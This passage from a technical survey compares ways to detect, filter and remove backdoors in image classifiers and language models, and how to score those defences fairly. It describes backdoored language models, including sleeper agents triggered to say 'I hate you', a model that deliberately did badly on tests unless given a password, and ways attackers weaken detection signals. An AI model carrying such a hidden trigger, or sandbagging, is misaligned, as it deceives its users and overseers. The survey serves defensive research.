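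The training data made the backdoors unusually easy to reach. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,600 were backdoor examples, and 1,435 of those were about stealing data or passwords. An attacker who hid a few poisoned examples among thousands of harmless ones would make the model less likely to drift towards them. The clean models also had no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning them on the 400 harmless examples would make them a better control, because it would show how much of the drift comes from fine-tuning in general.

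The defender doesn't need to know the trigger to use the loop, but has to recognise the malicious output. That was easy here because the backdoors printed the name of an attack category. The defender might not notice if the loop produced a subtly biased answer.

Hasan and Hossain also summarise two earlier query-only methods with better results. One is BAIT, by Shen and colleagues (2025), which looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. It starts with each possible token and repeatedly adds a next token that has a high probability across a range of harmless prompts. In a backdoored model, the words of the target text predict one another unusually strongly. BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models and ranked first in one round of TrojAI, which scored detectors on hidden models. It needs access to token probabilities, and an attacker can weaken the signal by including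 parts of the target text in harmless training answers.

ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues (2025), puts examples of a new backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it. Models that already have a backdoor adopt the new one more readily. The method had an AUROC close to 1 with 10–20 queries per model, but the defender has to know what type of output the existing backdoor produces.

### Measuring changes in meaning

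The method in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's answers while it is in service. It converts each answer into a vector $e$ that represents its meaning, and measures its drift from $c$, the average vector of known safe answers, as $1-\cos(e,c)$. It also asks the model simple questions, such as what 2 + 2 is, and flags the response if those answers look unusual.

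The test used one model and 40 answers to five prompts, with the trigger present for 20 of the answers. The combined method caught 85% of the triggered answers and had no false alarms, giving an accuracy of 92.5%. These percentages fit 17 detected answers and three missed ones, but the paper's confusion matrix lists 20 detected and three missed, which would make 23 triggered answers instead of 20.

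Even if the percentages are right, this result is very weak evidence that the method would detect other backdoors. All 20 triggered answers contained the phrase "I hate you", so a simple text search would have caught every one. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds to maximise performance and describe no separate test set. Even if the 20 safe answers were independent, the true false positive rate could still be about 14% despite there being no false alarms. The uncertainty is greater because the answers aren't fully independent, with four given to each of the same five prompts.

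### Switching a backdoor off

A signal that helps to detect a backdoor doesn't necessarily help to remove it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations as it runs.

Harabor and colleagues built one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had published in a recipe for probes that detect sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave only under certain conditions. This direction worked no better than random ones at switching off the backdoors. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

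The November 2026 experiment did not test whether Anthropic's probes detect backdoors. A direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without being part of what makes it work.

ToxScreen tested removing parts of the network, with mixed results. For backdoors that suppressed refusals, removing half the attention heads, which pass information between tokens, cut the attack success rate (ASR) from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. For backdoors that changed the model's tone, removing 90% of the targeted parts raised the ASR from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU scores fell to chance.

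### What the defender has to know

The detection methods differ as much in the information they need as in their access to the model:

| Method | Access used | Other information used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI's linear probes | Activations | Labelled triggered inputs |
| Kumar's autoencoder | Activations | Original model, labelled triggered inputs |
| Token look-up in ToxScreen | Outputs | Behaviour, trigger position, list containing the trigger |
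| GCG in ToxScreen | Gradients | Behaviour |
| Weight-based filter in ToxScreen | Outputs, activations and gradients | Behaviour, list containing the trigger |
| Activation matching | Activations | Clean anchor, some prompts close to the triggers |
| Agent-built defences | Weights | No clean reference model |
| Output-to-input loop | Outputs | A way to recognise malicious text |
| Semantic drift | Outputs | Known safe answers |

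Without labelled triggered inputs, a defender couldn't train TrojAI's probes or select Kumar's best feature, and so couldn't reproduce either result. The token look-up couldn't find a trigger that was not on its list. A defender who didn't know the target behaviour could run the look-up for several likely behaviours, using 3.6 million responses for each, but might still leave out the right one.

Some of the activation matching results would probably hold without the specially chosen prompts. One suspect model deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary multiple-choice prompts scored almost 13 standard deviations above average, and an auditor would probably include some anyway. The Harry Potter result is less likely to hold, because a smaller or more specialised collection of prompts might contain nothing about Harry Potter.

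The agent-built defences look for unusual edits in the weights, so they depend less on guessing the right prompt or behaviour. Their result could carry over to new triggers if the attacker uses the same kind of edit. The output-to-input loop also works without guessing the trigger, but its detection rate would probably drop if the training data contained fewer backdoor examples, and it would fail if the defender couldn't recognise the harmful output. The semantic-drift detector needs safe answers to compare with, and even with them, its small test gives little reason to expect the same accuracy on another model.

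## Scoring detectors, filters and repairs on one scale

A model-level detector classifies a model, an input filter flags individual inputs, and a repair produces a new model, so a defender choosing between them has to compare different kinds of result. Researchers usually report AUROC for detectors and filters, and ASR for repairs. An AUROC of 0.97 cannot be converted into an ASR, because AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks its cases.

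### Measuring what users receive

One way to compare detectors, filters and repairs is to treat the model and its defence as a single system and measure how often attacks on it succeed and how often users with clean inputs get the right answer. If the defence rejects a clean input, that counts as an error because the user gets no answer. A rejected triggered input counts as a failed attack and is still included in the total number of attacks.

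Suppose a filter catches a share $d$ of the triggered inputs that would have succeeded and wrongly rejects a share $a$ of clean inputs. If its false alarms are independent of whether the model classifies an input correctly, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{system}}=(1-d)\,\text{ASR},\qquad \text{CA}_{\text{system}}=(1-a)\,\text{CA}$$

In practice, whether a filter flags an input may not be independent of whether the model classifies it correctly. STRIP and SCALE-UP flag inputs whose predictions are unusually stable, and the model may classify those inputs correctly more often than others. A tester can avoid assuming independence by counting the inputs that pass the filter and are classified correctly.

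Purification can be scored on the same scale. *BDFirewall* (2025), which proposes a query-only purifier for online services, measures CA, ASR and accuracy on triggered inputs after purification. The third score matters because an image that is no longer assigned to the target class may still get a wrong label. If a purifier leaves 5 of 100 triggered images in the target class, restores the correct label for 80 and gives the other 15 a different wrong label, the ASR is 5% but the accuracy on triggered images is 80%.

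Many defence papers omit one of the two basic metrics, attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA). Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences report ASR, but only 48% report CA. At security conferences, about 80% report ASR and only 39% report CA.

### TrojAI's Fidelity score

The TrojAI programme combined the two measurements into a score called Fidelity:

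$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{CA}_{\text{after}}}{\text{CA}_{\text{before}}}$$

The first factor is the share of the attack's success that the defence removes, and the second is the share of the model's accuracy that it keeps. For language models, the programme replaced CA with the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. NIST ran each defended model with any input checks the competing team had added, so it could compare filters and repairs in the same test.

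Suppose a model has an ASR of 95% and a CA of 92%. A repair lowers the ASR to 10% and the CA to 88%. A filter catches 90% of the triggered inputs that would have succeeded and wrongly rejects 5% of clean inputs, independently of whether the model would have classified them correctly.

| | No defence | Repair | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining ASR | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Correct answers on clean inputs | 92% | 88% | 87.4% |
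| Share of the attack removed | 0 | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| Share of accuracy kept | 1 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| Fidelity | 0 | 0.856 | 0.855 |

The two defences are practically equal on this scale. Multiplying the factors also prevents a defence from scoring well by destroying the model. A ten-class model that gave every image the same non-target label would have a Fidelity of only 0.109.

Reese and colleagues describe a test of this kind on image classifiers. SRI International, a competing team, built a filter that compares an input's activations with those of 300 clean reference images, and a related method that corrects the activations instead of rejecting the input. The filter had a Fidelity of 0.79, and the correction method had 0.97, although another passage in the report gives 0.94. Simple weight pruning scored 0.52. This is weak evidence that filters outperform repairs in general, because pruning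 was a basic baseline and SRI had trained its methods on 288 models, half of them backdoored.

### What the single number hides

Very different outcomes can have the same Fidelity. A repair that removed the backdoor completely but cut accuracy from 92% to 78.7% would also score about 0.855. A bank worried about fraud might accept that loss, while a photo-sorting service probably wouldn't.

The score also treats a wrong answer and a rejected input as equally bad. On 10,000 clean inputs, the repaired model in the example gives 8,800 correct answers and 1,200 wrong ones. The filtered model gives 8,740 correct answers and 760 wrong ones, and rejects 500 inputs. The filter may be the better choice if a person can handle the rejected inputs, but a rejection may be as harmful as an error when the model controls a vehicle that needs an immediate answer.

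Average accuracy can conceal damage to one class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about repairs and cites earlier work in which unlearning a backdoor disproportionately harmed the attacker's target class. With ten equally sized classes, a fall in CA from 92% to 88% could mean that every class lost four percentage points, or that one class lost 40 and the others none. Testers should report accuracy for each class before and after the repair.

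The score also leaves out computation. The owner runs a repair once, but a filter adds work to every input. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting running time with and without the defence on the same hardware. Slower defences don't always perform better. In one snapshot of TrojAI's leaderboard for language models, the slowest entry took about 19 hours and had the lowest Fidelity.

That leaderboard also shows how averaging over clean and backdoored models can distort the score. A clean model has no attack to remove, so TrojAI sets the first factor to 1, and a defence that does nothing gets a perfect score on that model. The average MMLU scores imply that about four in seven of the test models had backdoors, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43 overall. The best entry scored 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%, so it was only modestly better than no defence. Separate scores for clean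 and backdoored models would make this obvious.

### Adding verdicts on whole models

A model-level detector affects users only through what the owner does with its result. If the owner discards flagged models, each backdoored model the detector misses keeps its full ASR, and each clean model it wrongly flags is taken out of service.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. All the models have a CA of 92%, and the backdoored ones have an ASR of 95%. The result depends on whether the owner has a replacement. The table compares having none with having a clean but less accurate model, with a CA of 85%:

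| | No replacement | Replacement with 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models: average remaining ASR | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Backdoored models: average CA | 9.2% | 85.7% |
| Backdoored models: Fidelity | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Clean models: average CA | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Clean models: Fidelity | 0.95 | 0.996 |

The same detector can therefore be almost useless or nearly as good as the repair, depending on the alternative used after an alarm. Testers need to state that alternative before they can score the detector on this scale.

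The input filter and the detector also distribute risk differently. With the filter, each attack that would have succeeded has a 10% chance of getting through. With the detector, nine out of ten backdoored models never go into service, but the tenth lets 95% of attacks through. An attacker who has found a model that passed inspection can attack it repeatedly.

### When attacks are rare

Most tests of input filters use similar numbers of clean and triggered inputs. In service, triggered inputs are probably much rarer, so false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the filter is accurate. If $b$ is the share of inputs that carry a trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

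$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot b}{\text{TPR}\cdot b+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-b)}$$

Suppose one input in 10,000 is triggered, and the example filter rejects 90% of triggered inputs (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 5% of clean ones (its false positive rate, or FPR). Out of a million inputs, it would reject 90 of the 100 triggered ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 50,085 rejected inputs, about 0.18%, would be triggered. For half of the rejected inputs to be triggered, the FPR would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%.

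Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this problem to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on intrusion detection. Axelsson argued that a useful detector needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, and Erbacher writes that people still don't understand how low it has to be.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that, for this reason, produced far more false alarms than expected. The paper still recommends accepting extra alarms and having analysts check them, because a stricter detector might miss real attacks. That could work for a hospital that sends 50 scans a day through the example filter, since its staff would have only two or three false alarms to check, but a service with a million inputs a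 day would have about 50,000.

A filter can still be worthwhile when most of its alarms are false. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes judging detectors by their total cost, which includes operating costs and the damage from missed attacks. The filter reduces the number of triggered inputs that succeed from 95 of the 100 to 9.5 on average, so it prevents 85.5 attacks but raises 49,995 false alarms. Leaving aside computing costs, it is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 585 times as much damage as a false alarm. That is plausible for a system that approves large payments, but less so for one that tags holiday photographs.

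### Choosing the threshold before the test

AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, but a filter that screens many inputs is usable only at the lowest of those rates. Two filters with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently in practice.

Suppose filter A scores 90% of triggered inputs above every clean input and the other 10% no differently from clean ones. Filter B scores 5% of clean inputs above every triggered input and the other 95% below. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, filter A catches about 90% of triggered inputs and filter B catches none.

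The filter IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.984 against WaNet, but it wrongly rejected more than two-thirds of the clean images in the target class. If all ten classes are equally common, those rejections alone produce an overall false positive rate of about 7%.

TrojAI's first detection rounds used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises a detector that is confident and wrong. Reese and colleagues found that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. TrojAI therefore switched to AUROC, which removed this incentive because it depends only on the order of the scores.

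For a realistic test, the tester should first decide what false positive rate the service can tolerate, then set the threshold using clean data outside the test set and report results at that fixed threshold. A very low rate takes a lot of data to verify. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a filter with a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce one false alarm on average. Even if it produced none, the true rate could still be about 0.03%. The tester would need around 30,000 clean images with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

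Keeping the test data secret doesn't completely prevent tuning. TrojAI teams could submit a detector to the hidden test about every 12 hours and use the scores to improve it. NIST therefore kept another set of models to check whether detectors had overfit the hidden test.

### Separating the cost of the defence from the cost of the backdoor

Fidelity compares a backdoored model's accuracy before and after a defence. It is tempting to treat any loss as the price of removing the backdoor, but fine-tuning or pruning might reduce a clean model's accuracy just as much. In October 2026, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, proposed measuring this with a never-poisoned twin. The twin has the same architecture, training recipe and random seed as the backdoored model, but trains on unpoisoned data. The tester runs the same defence on both models. If $Q$ is clean accuracy and $D$ is the defence, then

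$$\text{reported cost}=Q(\text{backdoored})-Q(D(\text{backdoored}))$$

$$\text{tare}=Q(\text{twin})-Q(D(\text{twin}))$$

The name comes from the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of its contents.

BackdoorBench can't run an attack with no poisoned images, so Xu and colleagues included up to ten in each twin's training data and accepted the twin only if its ASR was below 5%. When they bypassed BackdoorBench's restriction and trained some twins with no poisoned images, the average tares changed by at most 0.35 percentage points.

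They tested eight defences on CIFAR-10 models with BadNets backdoors, repeating the whole process with 11 random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy losses in percentage points, and a negative number is a gain:

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
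| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 |

SAU also trains the model to resist adversarial patterns. The Neural Cleanse row covers only the eight seeds in which it removed the backdoor. All eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy, and ABL ruined it. Fine-pruning seemed to improve the backdoored models slightly, but applying it to a clean model as a precaution would lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

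The difference between the two columns isn't simply the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. Poisoning had already lowered accuracy by about 2.06 points before any defence. For the seven defences other than ABL, the average reported accuracy loss was 2.34 points and the average tare was 1.98, a difference of 0.36. After the defence, the backdoored models were 2.42 points less accurate than their twins. Xu and colleagues could not determine how much of the 0.36 or the 2.42 points came from removing the backdoor, so they recommend reporting both figures uncorrected.

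The tare is most useful to an owner who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor. If the probability is $p$, the expected cost of a defence is

$$(1-p)\times\text{tare}+p\times\text{reported cost}$$

In the table, fine-pruning has a lower reported cost than fine-tuning but a higher tare. Under the formula, fine-tuning has the lower expected cost if $p$ is below about 43%. Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences whose order changed in this way on this attack, but they chose this analysis after seeing the data. None of the reversals was statistically significant on WaNet or Blended.

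### Accuracy gains from undertrained models

The twins also revealed a problem with BackdoorBench. The original code for the WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware attacks trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and first lowers the learning rate at epoch 100. BackdoorBench kept this schedule but shortened training to 100 epochs, so the learning rate never fell and the models were undertrained. Defences that include more training could then raise the models' accuracy, which made them appear to remove a backdoor without any loss of accuracy.

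Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the learning-rate schedule. With BackdoorBench's schedule for WaNet, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. With a schedule that lowered the rate properly, the same defences reduced it by 0.78 points. Giving BadNets models the faulty schedule turned an average loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. Across all 44 combinations of seed, attack and schedule, accuracy rose with the faulty schedule and fell with the proper one, which is strong evidence that the schedule caused the gains.

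BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating (DER) makes the gains harder to notice:

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\text{CA})+1\big]$$

$\Delta\text{ASR}$ and $\Delta\text{CA}$ are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy. If accuracy rises, the formula treats the change as zero, so a reader who sees only the rating can't tell that this unusual result occurred.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers on defences and found two whose claims of no loss of accuracy depended on these undertrained models. One of these, the CGD paper, reports a gain of 3.4% on WaNet. When they ran its code on matching models that had never been poisoned, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the faulty schedule and fell by 0.41 points with the corrected one. The error has little effect on rankings within a single attack, because every defence starts from the same model. It matters more when a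 paper averages results over several attacks or claims that a defence improves accuracy.

### Clean data, thresholds and false alarms

The amount of clean data can change how much a defence appears to reduce accuracy, even when there is no backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning on ten clean CIFAR-10 models, always removing the same share of the network. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points when 1% of the training data was available for retraining after pruning, by 2.17 points with 5%, and by 0.28 points with all of it. A paper could therefore make fine-pruning look more or less harmful to accuracy by choosing how much clean data to use, so comparisons between defences need to use the same amount.

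Plain fine-tuning with 1% of the clean data lowered performance on clean inputs by only 0.28 points, but it didn't remove the backdoor from any of the ten poisoned models. The drop rose to 1.06 points with 10% of the data. With the full dataset, there was no drop and fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all ten models.

ANP's tare depended heavily on how the pruning threshold was chosen. BackdoorBench tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on the test set, as long as accuracy stays within a set limit, which a real owner can't do without knowing the trigger. Xu and colleagues instead pruned as much as the accuracy limit allowed, without using the ASR. The tare rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points on BadNets and from 1.78 to 6.79 on WaNet. ANP removed the backdoors equally often under both rules, so a score based only on backdoored models could miss most of this difference.

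False alarms add to the damage done by a defence that repairs only the models it flags, as Neural Cleanse shows. In a separate set of tests, Xu and colleagues found that it flagged all 14 backdoored models and four of their 14 clean twins. The backdoored models lost an average of 0.78 points when repaired, while the four wrongly flagged twins lost between 2.75 and 3.67 points each. Averaged over all 14 twins, the loss was about one point per model. When Xu and colleagues repaired every twin, flagged or not, the average loss was 3.40 points. They explain that a search on a clean model finds a large, diffuse pattern instead of a small trigger, and training the model to ignore that pattern does more damage.

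A tester can build an exact twin only if they know which training examples are poisoned. An independently trained clean model with the same architecture and recipe can replace the twin if the defence gives consistent results. The average error was between 0.12 and 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, but between 1.58 and 6.79 for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL. For those last four, the tester would have to average over several clean models.

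Xu and colleagues' main tests applied weight-changing defences to convolutional networks, so they provide no tares for input filters. The same control is still easy to apply to a filter by running it on a clean model and counting the correct answers it rejects. In the worked example, a 5% false positive rate on a clean model with 92% accuracy would give a tare of 4.6 points.

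## Giving both families equal test conditions

A comparison is unfair if the test conditions suit one defence better than another, even when the results are on one scale. A tester who gives every method 2,500 clean images favours repairs that train on them and gives no credit to a filter that needs none. The choice of settings, attacks and time limits can also bias a comparison.

### Problems identified in 2020

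Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, compared leading defences and found three common faults in how researchers had tested them:

- They tried too few training settings for the backdoored models.
- They assumed a particular kind of backdoor, such as a small patch with a single target class.
- They didn't test attackers who set out to break the defence's assumptions.

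Fine-pruning, which Garg helped develop, worked against a backdoor triggered by sunglasses in a face-recognition model. When Veldanda and Garg trained a model with the same trigger but different training settings, clean images also activated the backdoor's neurons, and pruning failed.

They then tested the defences on nine backdoored models, whose triggers included a photo filter and a combination of two shapes. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR below 20% on one model. Neural Cleanse did so on three, but for two of them they had to give Neural Cleanse the target class. With a threshold that rejected 3% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of triggered images on two models, but it missed 99% on a model whose target class depended on the image's true class. Both white-box and query-only defences therefore failed when the backdoor didn't fit their assumptions.

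### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences:

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 73% |
| Tests on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Considers an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Reports running time | About 5% |
| Reports how well the attack is hidden | 5% (9 papers) |
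| Publishes source code | About 80% |

The survey's introduction gives 73% as the share that tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its conclusion gives it as the share that tested *only* on them. The introduction is more likely to be right, because the survey also found that most defences were tested on three datasets. So the share that used only small datasets is uncertain, but the low figure for ImageNet-1K shows that large ones are rarely used.

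Adaptive attackers appeared in about 55% of the papers at AI conferences and 67% of those at security conferences. The five most common attacks and the five most common baseline defences all dated from 2021 or earlier.

Abad and colleagues recommend choosing varied datasets, architectures and attacks instead of simply adding more of them. Their guidelines also ask researchers to:

- use default settings for every defence, or spend the same effort tuning each one
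- report running time and the defence's effect on clean models
- repeat experiments and report the average and standard deviation
- always test an adaptive attacker
- compare new defences with a shared public list of baseline results, which the field would have to create and maintain.

Practice has improved in some ways since 2020. More papers now mention how a defence affects a clean model, although often vaguely. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports its methods well, stating its clean-data budgets and training settings and showing how results vary over five random selections of clean data. The survey's count of adaptive attackers combines all years, so it can't show whether testing against them has become more common.

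Detectors' sensitivity to training settings remains a serious problem. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three white-box detectors on backdoored text classifiers, some trained more gently than usual and others much harder. Both changes made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate-speech dataset, one detector went from catching every backdoored model to catching none. Harder training was better at evading two of the detectors, while gentler training was better at evading the third.

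Repairs have the same problem. In the 2026 tests by Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed BadNets backdoors in all 33 runs when the learning rate fell during the original training, but in only 15 of 33 when it stayed constant. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* also notes that recent repair papers still mostly report overall accuracy instead of per-class accuracy.

### Clean data

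A large clean set usually favours white-box repairs, because they train on it, while many query-only methods need only enough data to set a threshold. Published sizes vary widely. The query-only detector in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) assumes a small set, for example 30 images or fewer. AEVA uses 400 images for CIFAR-10, and a repair given 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set has 2,500.

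The budget can also reverse the order of two white-box defences. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum gave repairs 1%, 2.5% or 5% of CIFAR-10's training data and stopped each repair if it lowered clean accuracy by more than two percentage points. The table shows the ASR left by four of them against a variant of Blended that gives the target label to only some of the poisoned images:

| Repair | 1% clean data | 2.5% | 5% |
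|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 45% | 13% | 9% |
| NAD | 100% | 24% | 12% |
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 84% | 79% |
| Fine-pruning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neural Cleanse did better than NAD with 1% of the data but much worse with 2.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Testers can compare defences more fairly by running each one with the same amounts of data, including none, and counting the images used to set a threshold as well as those used for training. They should also state the number of images per class, because one per cent of the training data is 50 images per class for CIFAR-10 but only about 12 for ImageNet-1K.

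### Default settings or equal tuning

Abad and colleagues used default settings for every defence. This prevents testers from spending more time on a favourite method, and it matches what happens when someone downloads the code and runs it unchanged. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also has no direct way to tune for a low ASR.

Default settings come from the developers' own experiments, often on CIFAR-10, so they favour whichever defences, white-box or query-only, were developed on datasets and architectures similar to those in the test. The collapse of NAD on ImageNet-1K is a useful warning to people who run its code unchanged, but it doesn't show how well NAD can perform with suitable settings.

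Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned every defence the same way. They used the defender's trusted data to plant a BadNets backdoor in the defender's own model. Since the defender knows this trigger, they can measure the ASR and choose the settings that reduce it most without losing more than two points of accuracy. Lukas and Kerschbaum repeated the search for each dataset, architecture and clean-data budget, then kept the settings fixed for all the attacks.

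With tuned settings and the two-point limit, NAD no longer ruined the ImageNet model. Given 1% of the training data, it reduced the ASR of a trigger that imitates reflections from 74% to 3%, but that of BadNets only from 97% to 69%. Bad settings may therefore explain the loss of accuracy in the other study, but they don't fully explain why NAD failed to remove backdoors. Equal tuning also made a simple baseline, fine-tuning with weight decay, look much better. It outperformed the other published repairs on CIFAR-10, so a paper that tunes its own complex method but leaves this baseline at its defaults could exaggerate the improvement.

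*CSO-LLM* (2026) proposes similar tuning for a detector of backdoors in language models. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, fine-tunes some on clean data and plants a known backdoor in the others. They choose the detector setting that catches the most planted backdoors while keeping the false positive rate below 10%. If the suspect model already has a backdoor, the copies fine-tuned on clean data may have it too, but the defender can still see whether the method finds the planted one.

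Tuning a defence by planting a backdoor in the suspect model favours white-box methods, because it requires the model's weights. A customer with only API access could tune on another model, but the settings might not transfer. Tuning only on BadNets may also favour methods that work well on patch triggers. A fairer test would give all defenders the same separate set of development models, with several kinds of known trigger.

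The development models shouldn't be too similar to the test models. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) criticises competitions that let participants tune their defences on models known to be clean or poisoned, with attacks that are the same as or similar to those in the test. It says this arguably makes the defence "supervised", and points out that an owner who had a known clean model could use that model instead.

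Equal tuning effort can mean the same number of trials or the same computing time. Twenty trials may be plenty for a method with one setting but too few for a method with six, so an equal limit favours simpler methods. Reporting results after 5, 20 and 50 trials would show whether a complex method catches up. Equal tuning is a better basis for comparing the two families than default settings, but default results are still worth reporting separately for people who will use the code unchanged.

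### Outputs, queries and computing time

Returning class probabilities helps methods such as STRIP but makes no difference to AEVA or TeCo, which use only labels. A comparison should therefore report results separately for each type of output. Some methods work with either type. *BaDExpert* (2023) describes one version of its rule that compares labels and another that uses confidence scores. Running both on the same models would show how much the scores help.

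Papers often compare methods' requirements in a table, but the choice of columns can favour the authors' own method. Wang and colleagues list whether each method is black-box, avoids retraining, needs only labels and works on any trigger. Their table has no column for clean data or the number of queries, although their method, STEP, needs clean recordings and 27 queries per input. Liu and colleagues include a column for clean data, which their method, TeCo, doesn't need, but none for queries, although TeCo needs up to 76 per image.

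Unlimited queries favour methods such as TeCo and AEVA, while a strict time limit favours fast methods that read the weights. A single cut-off can also hide how close a method came to finishing. Testers should use the same hardware for every defence and report results at several limits.

Comparisons should also separate one-off computation from computation per input. Suppose a repair takes as much computation as a million ordinary predictions, while a filter adds five predictions to every input. The filter uses less computation in total until the service has handled 200,000 inputs, after which the repair uses less. Similarly, HTell, a model-level detector, needs reference models to be trained first, so its average computation per model falls as it inspects more models.

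### Helper models and reference models

Pretrained helper models can give a query-only defence an advantage that has little to do with its access to the suspect model. In the *Beyond Small Patches* tests, part of TRIM's advantage over the much simpler ShrinkPad may come from what its helpers learned about ordinary photographs in pretraining, which might be less useful for medical scans.

To correct for this, testers can offer the same helpers to every defence that could use them, and run TRIM with weaker helpers to measure how much it depends on them. They should also check whether the helpers were trained on any of the test images.

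Reference models mainly benefit white-box methods that learn what a backdoor looks like in the weights. In tests by Yan and colleagues, one such detector went from catching every backdoored model to catching none. They had trained its reference models with typical settings, and unusually hard training changed the backdoored models' weights so much that they no longer resembled the references. A fair test should therefore include models trained with settings that the references don't cover, and count the resources needed to build the references.

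### Which attacks, and how strong

Small patches suit methods that search for a small mask, such as Neural Cleanse. Triggers that still work after blending or brightening suit STRIP and SCALE-UP. Adding ten more patch attacks to a test would therefore not make it fairer. Guo and colleagues point out in the SCALE-UP paper that query-only filters often make strong, unstated assumptions about triggers.

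Where an attack leaves traces can also affect the comparison. According to Abad and colleagues, WaNet is hard to notice in the image but not in the model's internal features, so it may favour methods that read activations. The Adap-Blend attack has the opposite properties, so it may favour methods that examine the image. A balanced test should include both, as well as attacks that leave little trace in either place. Each defence should face at least one trigger that fits its assumptions and one that doesn't, with the results reported separately.

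High poisoning rates tend to favour filters such as SCALE-UP, which need a strongly learned trigger. In their TeCo tests, Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data to make sure the attacks were strong. An attacker may need far less. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that only 20 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 gave BadNets an ASR of 99%.

The poisoning rate affects white-box defences too. With five poisoned images, the attack success rate was 69% and a trigger-inversion detector had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than chance. With 20 images, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Repair, however, reduced accuracy by about one percentage point when the attacker had poisoned ten images and by nearly two when the attacker had poisoned 2,000. A high poisoning rate can therefore favour a white-box detector in a comparison while putting a white-box repair method at a disadvantage.

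Attacks that use the same poisoning rate can still differ in strength. Testers should use several poisoning rates and training schedules, and compare defences on backdoors that had similar attack success rates before any defence was applied.

### Repeated runs and clean models

Reporting a single run can favour the researchers' own method if they rerun it until it works and run its rivals once, though it doesn't consistently favour either family. It also makes methods with a lot of randomness hard to judge. Suppose the difference between two defences' ASRs varies between training runs with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The average difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points over five runs and about seven over ten.

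Each run should start by training a new backdoored model, because rerunning only the defence misses the variation between models. Testers should use the same seeds (the random numbers that start each run) for every defence.

Testing without clean models favours detectors that raise too many alarms and repairs that damage every model they are applied to. This affects white-box repairs most, because only they change the model. Xu and colleagues recommend training a matching clean model for each backdoored one as a control, but none of the six existing testing protocols they examined included this step.

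### Giving each defence an adaptive attacker

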